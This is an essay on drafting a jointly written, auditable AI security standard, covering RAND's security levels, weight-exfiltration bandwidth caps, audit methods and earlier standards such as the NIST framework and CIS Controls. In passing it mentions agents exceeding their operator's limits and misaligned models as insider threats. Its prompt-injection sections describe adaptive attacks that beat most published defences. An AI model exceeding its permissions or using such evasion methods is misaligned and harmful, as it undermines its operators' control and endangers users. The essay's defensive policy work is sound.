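# Joint Standard-Setting for AI Security by Industry, Government, Academics and Hackers

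## The missing standard for AI security and the proposal to write one jointly

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the companies that build them, from theft, tampering and misuse. It also means protecting everyone else from AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) that exceed their permissions. To secure ordinary computers, an organisation can follow a short published list of safeguards, and an outsider can check whether they are in place. No such list for AI is generally accepted. In May 2026 Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official who works with the hacker conference DEF CON, proposed that AI companies, government, academics and hackers write one together and that courts then hold companies to it. "Hackers" here means independent researchers who look for flaws with lawful intent, while criminals are called "attackers".

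### What needs protecting, and from whom

Much of an AI company's value lies in its model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) built its study of AI security around the weights because they embody all the expensive inputs to the model: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and a knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the network before training), which they may be able to infer from the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring do not apply to the stolen copy.

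Weights are also comparatively easy to guard. In the largest models they run to terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice, and most people who work with a model never need to read them in full. The architecture is far smaller, and an engineer can memorize it. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can also give away some of the know-how about training. Developers collect much of their training data from public sources, so keeping it secret often matters less than preventing tampering. An attacker who slips doctored material into the data may be able to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

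Attackers can also target the model in use. Through apps and programming interfaces, they can word requests to get round its restrictions (a "jailbreak") or collect enough answers to train an imitation. Agents add further risk because they have access to files, accounts and other programs, and an attacker can misuse that access by planting text for the agent to read. People can break into the data centre, and a skilled eavesdropper can read signals that its equipment leaks. Attackers can bribe or extort staff, and a hostile state can try to get its own candidate hired. For the theft of weights alone, RAND counted 38 methods, the vast majority of which attackers had already used somewhere in the real world. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, since a bribed engineer can still do harm at a company that has patched every server.

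The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a Security Level to match each class. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 also has all the protections from levels 1 and 2.

| Security Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
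| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews, rewards for reported flaws |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
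| 5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND wrote in mid-2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI companies could reach level 3 within about a year and level 4 within two or three years with their own money, but that level 5 would take at least five years and active help from national-security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group drafting a standard for level 5, is more hopeful and aims to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Safeguards that would stop a criminal gang may do very little against such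 an attacker, so a list of controls is hard to judge until its writers say which class of attacker it is meant to stop.

### Security, safety and ordinary cybersecurity

Gekker and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intention, although they want standards to cover both. AI safety deals with unintended harm, such as a medical model recommending the wrong dose, while AI security deals with people who mean to exploit, manipulate or degrade a system. AI security includes most of ordinary cybersecurity, which protects computers, networks and data whatever their purpose, since an attacker can use a stolen password to break into an AI company as readily as a bank. AI systems also have weaknesses that conventional software lacks, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks and poisoned training data.

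AI agents make it harder to separate safety from security. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two other US agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, although neither the operator nor any adversary told it to. Such an incident has no human attacker, so on a strict reading it is a safety matter. But if the agent breaks into another company's computers, that company has suffered a break-in, and the remedies look much like those for any other. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against it to overlap substantially with defences against hostile states, though their first draft has no measures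 specific to it. So there is good practical reason to treat agents that exceed their permissions as a security matter.

### Controls, frameworks, standards and audits

A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation must have in place, such as requiring a hardware key for every login to a server that holds weights. A framework is looser. It is a structured set of goals that each organisation adapts to its circumstances and pursues as far as it chooses. The best-known example is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The CIS Controls, which the non-profit Center for Internet Security maintains, are a list of things to do, currently under 18 headings. A standard is a published, agreed statement of what organisations should do, and it can be written as a list of controls or as a framework. In an audit, an independent assessor uses evidence such as logs and system settings to decide whether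 an organisation meets the standard.

RAND observed that general cybersecurity frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, so organisations can reach very different ideas of what adequate security is. That is tolerable while a company mainly endangers itself, but much less so when a theft from one company could endanger the public. Prescriptive lists carry a risk too, because staff may work through the list and neglect weak points specific to their own organisation. RAND leaned towards prescription when it described its five levels, but declined to call the result a complete standard.

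### From a complaint about red teaming to Braun's proposal

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it under agreed rules, and governments have urged AI companies to do it. In early 2025 hackers objected that nobody had settled what the tests were supposed to test. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, the first in a yearly series on findings from the conference, included a chapter titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". In it, Sven Cattell, who leads DEF CON's AI Village, argued that the public cannot red-team a model when the documents describing what it should do are fragmentary, because testers cannot show that a model has departed from its purpose unless that purpose is agreed. In practice, Cattell wrote, red teaming an AI model has come to mean running a set of evaluations and reporting the results, and evaluations look for known problems. In conventional security,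 red teams are meant to find unknown problems.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran into the same confusion. In the conversations behind CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, people nearly always took "red-teaming" to mean typing prompts into a language model. To someone trained in cybersecurity, the term suggests an attack on the model itself and the software around it. Braun similarly asks whether the tester is attacking the ChatGPT app on a phone, the data centre, the model and its weights, or the data that trained it.

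Braun directs the University of Chicago's Cyber Policy Initiative, which produces the *Almanack* with DEF CON, and he was acting Principal Deputy National Cyber Director at the White House. He made his proposal in *Bridging Hackers and Government*, an episode of the security company Forcepoint's podcast. He said there is "no industry definition of what AI security is right now" and that AI has nothing like the NIST framework or the CIS Controls. He would bring together industry, government, academics and the research community, "like the hackers", as he says happened when NIST produced its framework. He would prefer the group to write something less complicated than that framework and closer to the 18 CIS Controls. He would then leave matters to case law, with people suing companies that had not implemented what counts as best practice or due care (the level of caution a court expects of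 a reasonable party). He hopes the rulings would push other companies to improve.

He put all this in a few sentences, without saying who would convene the work, who would do the assessing or what class of attacker the standard should address. He also overstated the gap a little. Two months earlier, the SL5 Task Force had published a preliminary draft that AI company staff had worked on with government partners and security researchers. But that draft concerns the rarest and strongest attackers, and its first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings. There is still no short, agreed list of measures for the lower security levels.

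The hackers' complaint does not necessarily support Braun's remedy, either. Cattell wanted a better system for reporting flaws, modelled on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the shared catalogue of software flaws started in 1999. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* described the demand similarly. Cattell would have left the details of red teaming to each vendor and set detailed requirements for how vendors receive flaw reports. In February 2026 the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), announcing the second *Almanack*, called global standards for AI red teaming "largely performative" and reported a call for non-governmental standards bodies that are trusted worldwide. Braun's May proposal would include government in setting the standards. These ideas are compatible, since a list of controls could require a company to run a flaw-reporting programme, but people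 who agree that red teaming lacks a definition may still disagree about who should define it.

### Why four groups

AI companies know where their model weights are stored, who needs access to them and which safeguards would halt research, but they cannot responsibly publish much of this. Government agencies know about the most capable attackers. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of from highly resourced states had never become public, so anyone who relies on published incidents to draft a standard will underestimate the threat.

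Academics can test whether a safeguard works before anyone requires it, and their careers do not depend on selling it. This testing matters because some safeguards that sound obvious are not ready. Thiergart and colleagues, for instance, would require companies to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, but concede that reliable detection remains an open research problem. Hackers bring large numbers of people and an outside perspective. The AI Village argues that a large crowd working together can find problems better than a few experts, who tend to make discoveries slowly.

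### Five premises

Braun left much of the reasoning unstated. The proposal depends on five premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. AI companies spend less on security than the risk to others warrants. Gekker and colleagues give an economic reason: each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefit spreads across society and brings the company little. Three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. The argument is a standard one and does not depend on who makes it, but it does not show how large the shortfall is.

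2. Security experts know enough to write controls that lower the risk. RAND interviewed 32 experts and found strong agreement on levels 1 and 2 and some variation on level 3. On the top two levels, opinions ran from the view that level 3 measures would hold off every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The premise looks much safer for common crime than for espionage.

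3. The four groups together write better controls than any one of them. Their different knowledge is a reason to expect this. Against it, every added party brings interests as well as knowledge, and a text that all four can accept may be vaguer than one that NIST or a few company engineers would have written alone.

4. Outsiders can check compliance. Gekker and colleagues contrast requirements for encryption and access controls with measurable properties, which an auditor can verify, with an instruction to "adequately protect" the weights, on which the auditor can only offer an opinion. If outsiders cannot check, the standard amounts to a promise.

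5. Someone with power will penalise failure. Braun looks to the courts, but a regulator could do it, and so could a large customer that refuses to buy. The first premise makes this one necessary: a company that gains little from extra security has little reason to pay for it merely because a document recommends it.

### The rival answers

Some people want the state to set and enforce the rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels and matching safeguards within six months, with independent examiners inside the companies. Illinois has already passed a law requiring large developers to protect their model weights starting 1 January 2027, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

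Others would let the industry write the rules and certify those who follow them. The Open Secure AI Alliance, described in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026), has so far introduced guidelines called SAFE.

Voluntary guidance is the approach of NIST, NSA and CISA, whose ten practices for preventing and handling control incidents bind nobody.

The case for waiting is that practice should settle before it becomes a formal standard. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the British government's plan to work out best practice with developers first, without seeking to mandate requirements, and let formal standards draw on it later.

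## What makes a security control auditable

Braun wants a list that outsiders can check, so the wording of each entry matters a lot. Making a control auditable mostly means adding the details that people leave out when they state a goal: who must act, on which systems, to what limit, how often, and what evidence and test will show whether the control has been met.

### The parts of a control

The usual model is NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). It sorts controls into 20 families, including access control, personnel security and incident response. Each entry starts with a base control, a short statement of what the organisation must do. A discussion explains the control's purpose, and optional "enhancements" strengthen it or make it more specific.

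NIST uses its control on audit log storage as an example. The base control requires an organisation to set aside enough storage to meet its own log retention rules, which appear as a blank in square brackets. An enhancement requires it to copy the logs to a different system, at a frequency that is also left blank. Some blanks accept any value, while others offer a list of choices. A law or regulation may set the value. Otherwise the organisation chooses it, so one catalogue can serve very different organisations.

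A companion volume, last fully revised for the current catalogue (NIST, 2022), explains how to assess the controls. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts its procedures for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information. It breaks each requirement into statements that an assessor can find "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The assessor has three methods: examining documents, settings and records; interviewing the people responsible; and testing a mechanism by running it and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

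The worked example concerns privileged accounts, which have administrator powers. The assessor must confirm that the company has defined who may hold these accounts, that nobody else holds one, and that holders use an ordinary account for work that doesn't need those powers. A finding of "other than satisfied" can also mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information, so a company gains nothing by withholding evidence.

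A weakness of the example is that the assessor checks whether the company has defined who may hold the accounts, but not whether the definition is a good one. A company that wrote "all engineers" and kept to it would pass. If an AI security list is meant to set a minimum for everyone, it has to specify the important details itself.

Assessors can also differ in how thoroughly they examine a control. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* distinguishes an examination's depth from its coverage. Depth ranges from reading a document for obvious errors and omissions to analysing it in detail, and coverage ranges from a small representative sample to a much larger one. Unless a standard sets both, two companies can hold the same certificate after very different examinations.

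### Rewriting a vague requirement

The treatment of privileged accounts offers a pattern for AI agents. Suppose a draft standard says that agents "should have no more access than they need". Few people would object to it, but no assessor could apply it without guessing what each agent needs. The drafters could repair it in six steps (the numbers here are only illustrations):

1. Name who must act. The company's head of security approves each agent's access in writing.
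2. Name the asset. The rule covers every account through which an agent can reach source code, cloud servers or model weights.
3. Replace "need" with a list and a limit. An account carries only the permissions approved for its task, and they lapse after 24 hours unless an employee renews them.
4. Set a frequency. Every week, software compares the permissions in force with the approved lists, and the company removes any excess within a day.
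5. Name the evidence. For a year, the company keeps the approved lists, the weekly comparisons and a log of every refused request.
6. Describe the test. The assessor compares the permissions of all agent accounts with the lists. From 30 accounts picked at random, the assessor then attempts something that is not on the list. The company passes if the permissions match and the system refuses and logs every attempt.

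The result is much longer than the original sentence, but two assessors who apply it should reach the same finding. They can check every account, because the accounts are finite and the system records what each may do. They still cannot tell whether the approved lists are sensible. The drafters could ban some permissions outright, for example by forbidding agents to create accounts or switch off their own logging, but they would then have to deal with companies with a good reason for an exception.

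General guidance on AI leaves much of this work undone. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reviewed line by line NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Four industry experts then checked the findings. The paper identified 136 concerns, meaning recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. The causes included controls that were unenforceable as worded, processes with missing steps, and ambiguous specifications. By the paper's count, the NIST framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed.

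I would not lean on that percentage.

The reviewers chose the risks against which they scored each document, and the scores for likelihood and severity are their own judgements. The study acknowledges that none of the three documents is a security standard, but it examined them because organisations use them as if they were. The work ended in May 2024, so it does not cover the AI security drafts of the past two years. It still gives good reason to think that general AI guidance is a poor substitute for a list of controls.

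### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements

The rewritten rule on agents tells a company exactly what to do. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of seven American security regimes, call such a requirement prescriptive. An outcome-based requirement states the result and leaves the means to the organisation. A risk-informed requirement varies with the threats that each organisation faces. A rule against copying model weights could take any of these forms:

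| Type | Possible wording | What the auditor checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Data leaves the weight store at no more than 10 megabits per second | A device and a measured speed | The number may suit one company badly, or go out of date |
| Outcome-based | Nobody can copy the weights out in under two weeks | The company's plan and its reasoning | Auditors may disagree about the reasoning |
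| Risk-informed | Limits on outgoing data match the company's assessment of likely thieves | The assessment, and whether the limits follow from it | A company that underrates the threat can justify weak limits |

Prescriptive rules are the easiest to audit. A security manager who worked under the US rules for classified information told Mitch and colleagues that their lack of ambiguity made them easier to understand and follow. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and one also worried about box-ticking. Prescriptive rules work best where organisations are similar. The payment card industry can specify network controls in detail because merchants and banks handle similar data. Even there, a company may use a different control if it shows that it meets the same objective.

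Chemical sites vary much more, so the American programme for them set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft. A fence makes little sense for a single laboratory on an open university campus, where locks on the building would do more. Somebody then has to review each site's plan, and reviewers will disagree about what is sufficient. Organisations also need skill to follow flexible rules. Smaller American health-care providers had trouble completing the risk assessments that their rules required.

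The few leading AI companies have security staff who can write a risk assessment. They also use broadly similar hardware, which makes prescriptive rules practical for data centres and networks. Methods of attacking models change too fast for prescriptive rules to work against them. A mixture of prescriptive rules and risk assessment therefore seems right, and Mitch and colleagues also propose one for AI security rules enforced by government.

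### An easy case: how fast data can leave

The limit on outgoing data comes from the draft SL5 standard. NIST's original control requires an organisation to "prevent the exfiltration of information" (its removal without permission) and to run tests as often as it chooses. No auditor could certify that an organisation prevents all exfiltration. Thiergart and colleagues add a more concrete measure, hardware that limits how fast data can leave the isolated network holding the weights.

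The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief would need about 4.4 hours to copy it at 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set the cap according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. At 10 megabits per second, an undetected thief could still copy the weights in under three weeks. Making the copy take a year would require a cap of about half a megabit per second. A thief could also compress the weights to half a byte each before sending them, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. The copy would then take 4.6 days at 10 megabits per second.

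A lower cap also restricts legitimate use. Ten megabits per second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens of plain text a second (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters on average), enough for about 6,000 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. That might suit a company's own researchers, but a popular chatbot would need far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. They also state that the control assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they require other controls where this is false.

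An auditor would begin with the network diagram and then inspect the cables, since the cap on outbound data is useless if a second connection bypasses it. If two sites hold copies of the same model, the auditor has to add their caps together, because a thief could take half the model from each. The auditor would also use interviews to find out who can replace the device that enforces the cap and who receives its alarms. To test the cap, the auditor could send dummy data out at full speed for several hours, measure what arrives, and try to raise the limit from an ordinary administrator's account.

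The cap does not prevent all theft or misuse. Under the draft, larger transfers go on encrypted drives, so the auditor also needs a register of the drives and who holds their keys. A 10-megabyte file describing the architecture or a training method takes only eight seconds to send over a 10-megabit-per-second connection. Customers can still collect the model's answers to train an imitation, and an intruder can still misuse the model or tamper with it in place.

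### A hard case: resisting prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys them instead of its user. A drafter might write that "the model resists prompt injection" and add a test to make this auditable. Suppose the assessor picks 300 injection attempts at random from a large collection and the model withstands all of them.

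If the model fails on a fraction *p* of the collection, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 4.9% for *p* = 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time or more would pass all 300 trials in fewer than 1 in 20 audits, so after 300 successes the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no trials fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials.

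The bound holds only for further attempts drawn at random from the same collection. Even an attacker who kept drawing at random, against a model with a 1% failure rate, would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 tries. A more capable attacker watches how the model responds, changes the text and tries again, and soon arrives at attempts unlike anything in the collection. More trials do not solve this, because even three million without a failure would lower the bound to one in a million only for that collection.

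Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The team used programs that propose a text, score the result and revise the text based on the score. It also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of the attacks.

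Two of the defences add instructions or markers to keep the model's attention on the user's task. Attacks from a fixed, known set succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, about what an assessor would expect after 300 trials without a successful attack. The adaptive search raised the success rate above 95%. For a model trained to withstand injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Separate filters that screen text for attacks did little better. Three let through more than 90%, and the most resistant let through 71%. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

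Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not set out to measure what each success required. Their results therefore show that the defences can be broken, but not that any petty criminal could break them. The researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. The experiments are also more than a year old, and newer models may hold up better, but a company that claims this should have to demonstrate it against attackers who adapt.

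*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. The paper argues that defences last longer when they depend on something an attacker cannot easily change, such as a record of where a text came from, and that combining detectors of unrelated kinds should help. But Nasr and colleagues attacked stacked filters and found that stacking did not solve the problem, and their evidence deserves more weight than an argument for a new set of detectors. Records of origin are more promising, because software can enforce a rule about where a text came from without judging what it means.

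### NIST's proof and fixed lists of controls

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters placed around a model, can withstand every hostile prompt. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev wrote the proof by adapting Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, begins with a policy that forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many of these, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. He then considers a checker, a program that confirms a statement when it receives a valid proof. The argument runs as follows:

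1. Choose a large number *n* and take the statement "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n*".
2. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and all proofs and print the first prompt that the checker confirms.
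4. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes up about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, it is much shorter than *n*.
5. So a program shorter than *n* has printed a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, and the checker can never confirm the statement, even where it is true.

A second theorem extends the result to models that accept prompts of limited length.

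Vassilev's formal argument does not seem to prove his conclusion that some harmful prompt will get past any policy. The checker cannot confirm a certain fact about the length of programs, but a filter does not need that fact to block a prompt. A filter that refuses everything is also a fixed rule, and no prompt gets past it, though the product would be useless. The conclusion is still very plausible for systems that people would want to use, but the experiments on adaptive attacks are better evidence for it than the proof. As Vassilev points out, the proof also does not show how an attacker could find a working prompt or how much effort the search would take.

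The result counts against one kind of entry in a list of controls, a promise that the model will refuse every forbidden request, and against any certificate that treats such a promise as settled. It does not count against fixed lists of controls in general, because Vassilev analyses only attacks that arrive through the prompt, even though he defines guardrails broadly enough to include network protections and approval procedures. A device that limits bandwidth does not interpret prompts, so no prompt can make it exceed its limit unless an agent that reads the prompt has the power to change the device's settings. That possibility is a good reason to fix the limit in hardware.

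Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. A fixed list can require all of these. For example, it could replace "the model resists prompt injection" with a requirement that, before each release and every month afterwards, a team that knows how the defences work spends at least 200 hours trying to make the agent take any of 20 forbidden actions. The company would then have to block each successful method within seven days and test again. The numbers are again only illustrations.

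An auditor can check all of that from contracts, logs and dates, and can repeat some of the attacks. A pass would show that the company searched hard for flaws and fixed them quickly, but not that the model is safe from the next attacker. The team could also record how many hours it needed for its first success. A rise in that figure from one release to the next would be some evidence of progress towards Vassilev's stated goal of making attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

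### What experts know how to write

The second premise of Braun's proposal was that security experts know enough to write controls that lower the risk. This is largely true for infrastructure. Bandwidth limits, encryption and access logs do not depend on a model's judgement, and assessors have long experience checking such controls. The doubts concern the strongest attackers. For example, Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against hostile states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

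Controls on personnel are easy to audit, but their effect is harder to judge. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks at each level, and ask whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. An auditor can confirm that an interview took place but not that the employee is loyal. A rule that two people must approve any critical operation on the weights is more dependable, because a thief would have to corrupt or deceive both, and an auditor can test whether the system enforces the rule.

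The premise is weakest for model behaviour. Nobody has shown how to write a control that guarantees a model will resist an attacker who adapts, so a list of controls can require only searching for flaws and fixing them.

Agent permissions are much more like infrastructure, since software outside the model can enforce them even after an attacker has taken control of the agent. But they do not prevent misuse of the agent's legitimate access. An agent that may read a customer's email and send replies can forward that email to a thief without exceeding its permissions. The company could require a person to approve any message to a new address. This would make the agent somewhat less convenient, but an auditor could test the rule in a few minutes.

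## Three earlier standards that companies, officials and researchers wrote together

Three American precedents are relevant to Braun's third premise, that the four groups write better controls together. He cites two of them, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the CIS Controls. The third is a pair of drafting processes organised between 2015 and 2021 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. The NTIA processes are less well known, but hackers had a clearer role in them.

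### What makes a process multi-stakeholder

In a multi-stakeholder process, several kinds of affected parties draft a text together under published rules. Anyone affected can join without an invitation or a large fee. No single interest, such as software vendors, has enough seats to outvote everyone else. The group publishes its drafts and answers the comments it receives, including those it rejects. It agrees in advance whether to decide by vote or by consensus, which usually means general agreement, not unanimity. A participant who thinks the group has broken its rules can appeal. The US government's policy on standards, Circular A-119, describes voluntary consensus bodies similarly.

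In a public consultation, by contrast, one body writes the text, invites comments and decides what to do with them. In late 2019 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a draft order requiring most federal agencies to tell outsiders how to report flaws in their systems. CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) counts over 200 recommendations from more than 40 sources, including individual security researchers and academics. CISA praised the comments but made the decision itself. An industry consortium shares decisions only among its members, as the card companies did when they set up a body to run the payment card standard.

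The agency in charge may listen to hackers as carefully in a good consultation as in joint standard-setting, but in a consultation it can go ahead over their objections.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

On 12 February 2013 President Obama signed an executive order that gave NIST one year to produce a framework for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. According to NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1*, NIST got the job because it is not a regulator and has long worked with industry, academia and other agencies. The order called for a flexible, cost-effective and technology-neutral framework that would allow for differences between organisations.

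Two weeks later NIST asked the public which security standards companies already used and how well those standards worked, and received more than 270 responses. The first workshop, in April, was an online broadcast that explained the plan. At the second, in Pittsburgh in late May, NIST staff led three days of parallel discussions and learned what was working, where companies wanted more guidance and which topics the framework should avoid.

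NIST published an annotated outline on 1 July, and participants worked through it at a third workshop in San Diego. By the end of August NIST had turned the outline into a full draft. Small groups reviewed the draft in Texas in September, and the feedback included a request to express the core of the framework as outcomes. NIST received more than 200 further comments during a 45-day comment period in the autumn. A fifth workshop, in North Carolina, had separate sessions for small and medium-sized businesses. NIST published version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

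NIST credits the result to more than 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments. A person who went to several workshops may be counted several times, and the 15,000 presumably includes each separate point in a long submission. Still, NIST made a considerable effort to reach people, holding the workshops in different parts of the country and broadcasting them live.

NIST also kept control of the text. After each workshop, its staff summarised the discussion, chose what to use and wrote the next draft. The official notice, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework* (2014), describes a document that NIST developed from information it had collected. The consultation was unusually thorough, but NIST did not share the final decision with participants.

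Congress reinforced NIST's role in a 2014 law, and the framework had spread beyond critical infrastructure by its fifth anniversary, according to Dark Reading's *5 Years of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2019). NIST issued version 1.1 in 2018 and version 2.0 in 2024. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that version 2.0 remains voluntary and still consists of outcomes grouped into functions, categories and subcategories.

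### The CIS Controls

The CIS Controls started with a much smaller group. In the mid-2000s, Tony Sager led a large team at the National Security Agency (NSA) that looked for weaknesses in computer systems. In *What's in a Name?*, Sager recalls that the team kept finding the same problems everywhere. Defenders already had plenty of official guidance, but the question Sager heard most often was "what do I do first?" The team met to answer it, knowing that no single list could cover all of cybersecurity. The result was a two-page letter to friends elsewhere in government.

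The letter grew into a large volunteer project under the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its formal title called the "20 Most Important Controls" "Consensus Audit Guidelines", so the volunteers had auditors in mind from early on. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) dates the work from 2008 and credits a grass-roots consortium of companies, government agencies, institutions and individuals. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, later took over the list, and most people came to know it as the "SANS Top 20". By 2015 the Council on CyberSecurity had the list, and that year the council became part of CIS.

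Sager does not describe how the volunteers settled disagreements. Today, CIS reviews the list through what it calls a consensus-based process, in which practitioners from government, industry and academia pool their knowledge of the attacks they are seeing. The governing principle is "offense informs defense", meaning that a safeguard is included because it would stop or limit actual attacks. This gives the drafters a basis for rejecting pet projects that they would not have in a general discussion of good security.

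Version 7.1 introduced three implementation groups. The first contains the safeguards that CIS considers the minimum for every organisation, and the other two help organisations of different sizes decide what to add. CIS used to call the minimum "basic cyber hygiene" but changed "basic" to "essential" after some readers took it to mean "easy". In 2021, version 8 rearranged the list by activity, regardless of who manages each device, which reduced the number of controls from 20 to 18. The current version, 8.1, released in June 2024, adds governance and matches its categories to version 2.0 of the NIST framework. By CIS's count, laws in 11 states refer to the Controls.

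Each of the 18 controls is a heading, such as "Account Management", with specific safeguards beneath it. Version 8 has 153 safeguards in total, according to the vendor ciso.inc. Braun is right that the controls are simpler to apply than the NIST framework, but a comparable AI standard would still be fairly long, and most of the arguments would be about what goes under the headings.

### The NTIA processes

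NTIA, like NIST, had no power to regulate security. Washington Technology's *Government wants better cyber info-sharing with industry* (2016) describes NTIA as bringing interested groups together and trying to build consensus on best practice. NTIA (2021) said it "acts as the convener, but stakeholders drive the outcomes."

In March 2015 NTIA asked the public which security problems might benefit from this kind of joint process. From the answers, it chose the relationship between companies and the outsiders who find flaws in their products. Companies with no plan for handling reports of flaws sometimes threatened the finders with legal action. NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process* states the aim as a consensus on voluntary principles for working together.

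HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* notes that any interested person could take part. NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016) lists active security researchers (hackers), software and security companies, academics, civil society groups and industries new to the subject as participants. They met in person four times between September 2015 and November 2016 and did most of the drafting in working groups and conference calls. NTIA posted drafts and raw notes of the discussions. In the unedited notes from the last meeting (NTIA, 2016), participants considered how a researcher could act in good faith and still cause trouble, with ransomware attacks on hospitals as an example.

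Three documents came out in December 2016, less than 15 months after the first meeting:

- A survey of almost 700 researchers and technology providers. Most researchers who reported flaws to companies valued direct and open communication but still feared legal consequences.
- A template for a company's first disclosure policy, written mainly for industries in which a flaw could injure someone.
- Draft guidelines for flaws that affect several companies at once, which the group wrote with FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

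NTIA's next security project of this kind to influence federal rules concerned the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components and the components inside them. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, an organisation with SBOMs can look up which of its programs contain it. In Nextgov's *NTIA to Host Proof-of-Concept Summit in Software Transparency Effort* (2020), NTIA's Allan Friedman explained why few SBOMs existed: "No one was asking for it, so no one was supplying it."

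The work began in July 2018 with a meeting of security researchers, software makers and their customers. Medical device makers and health-care organisations took part together, although they had clashed over who should be liable for security breaches. They produced a trial SBOM early on and reported what had worked and what had gone wrong, which gave the other groups practical results to discuss. NTIA published the participants' first documents in November 2019.

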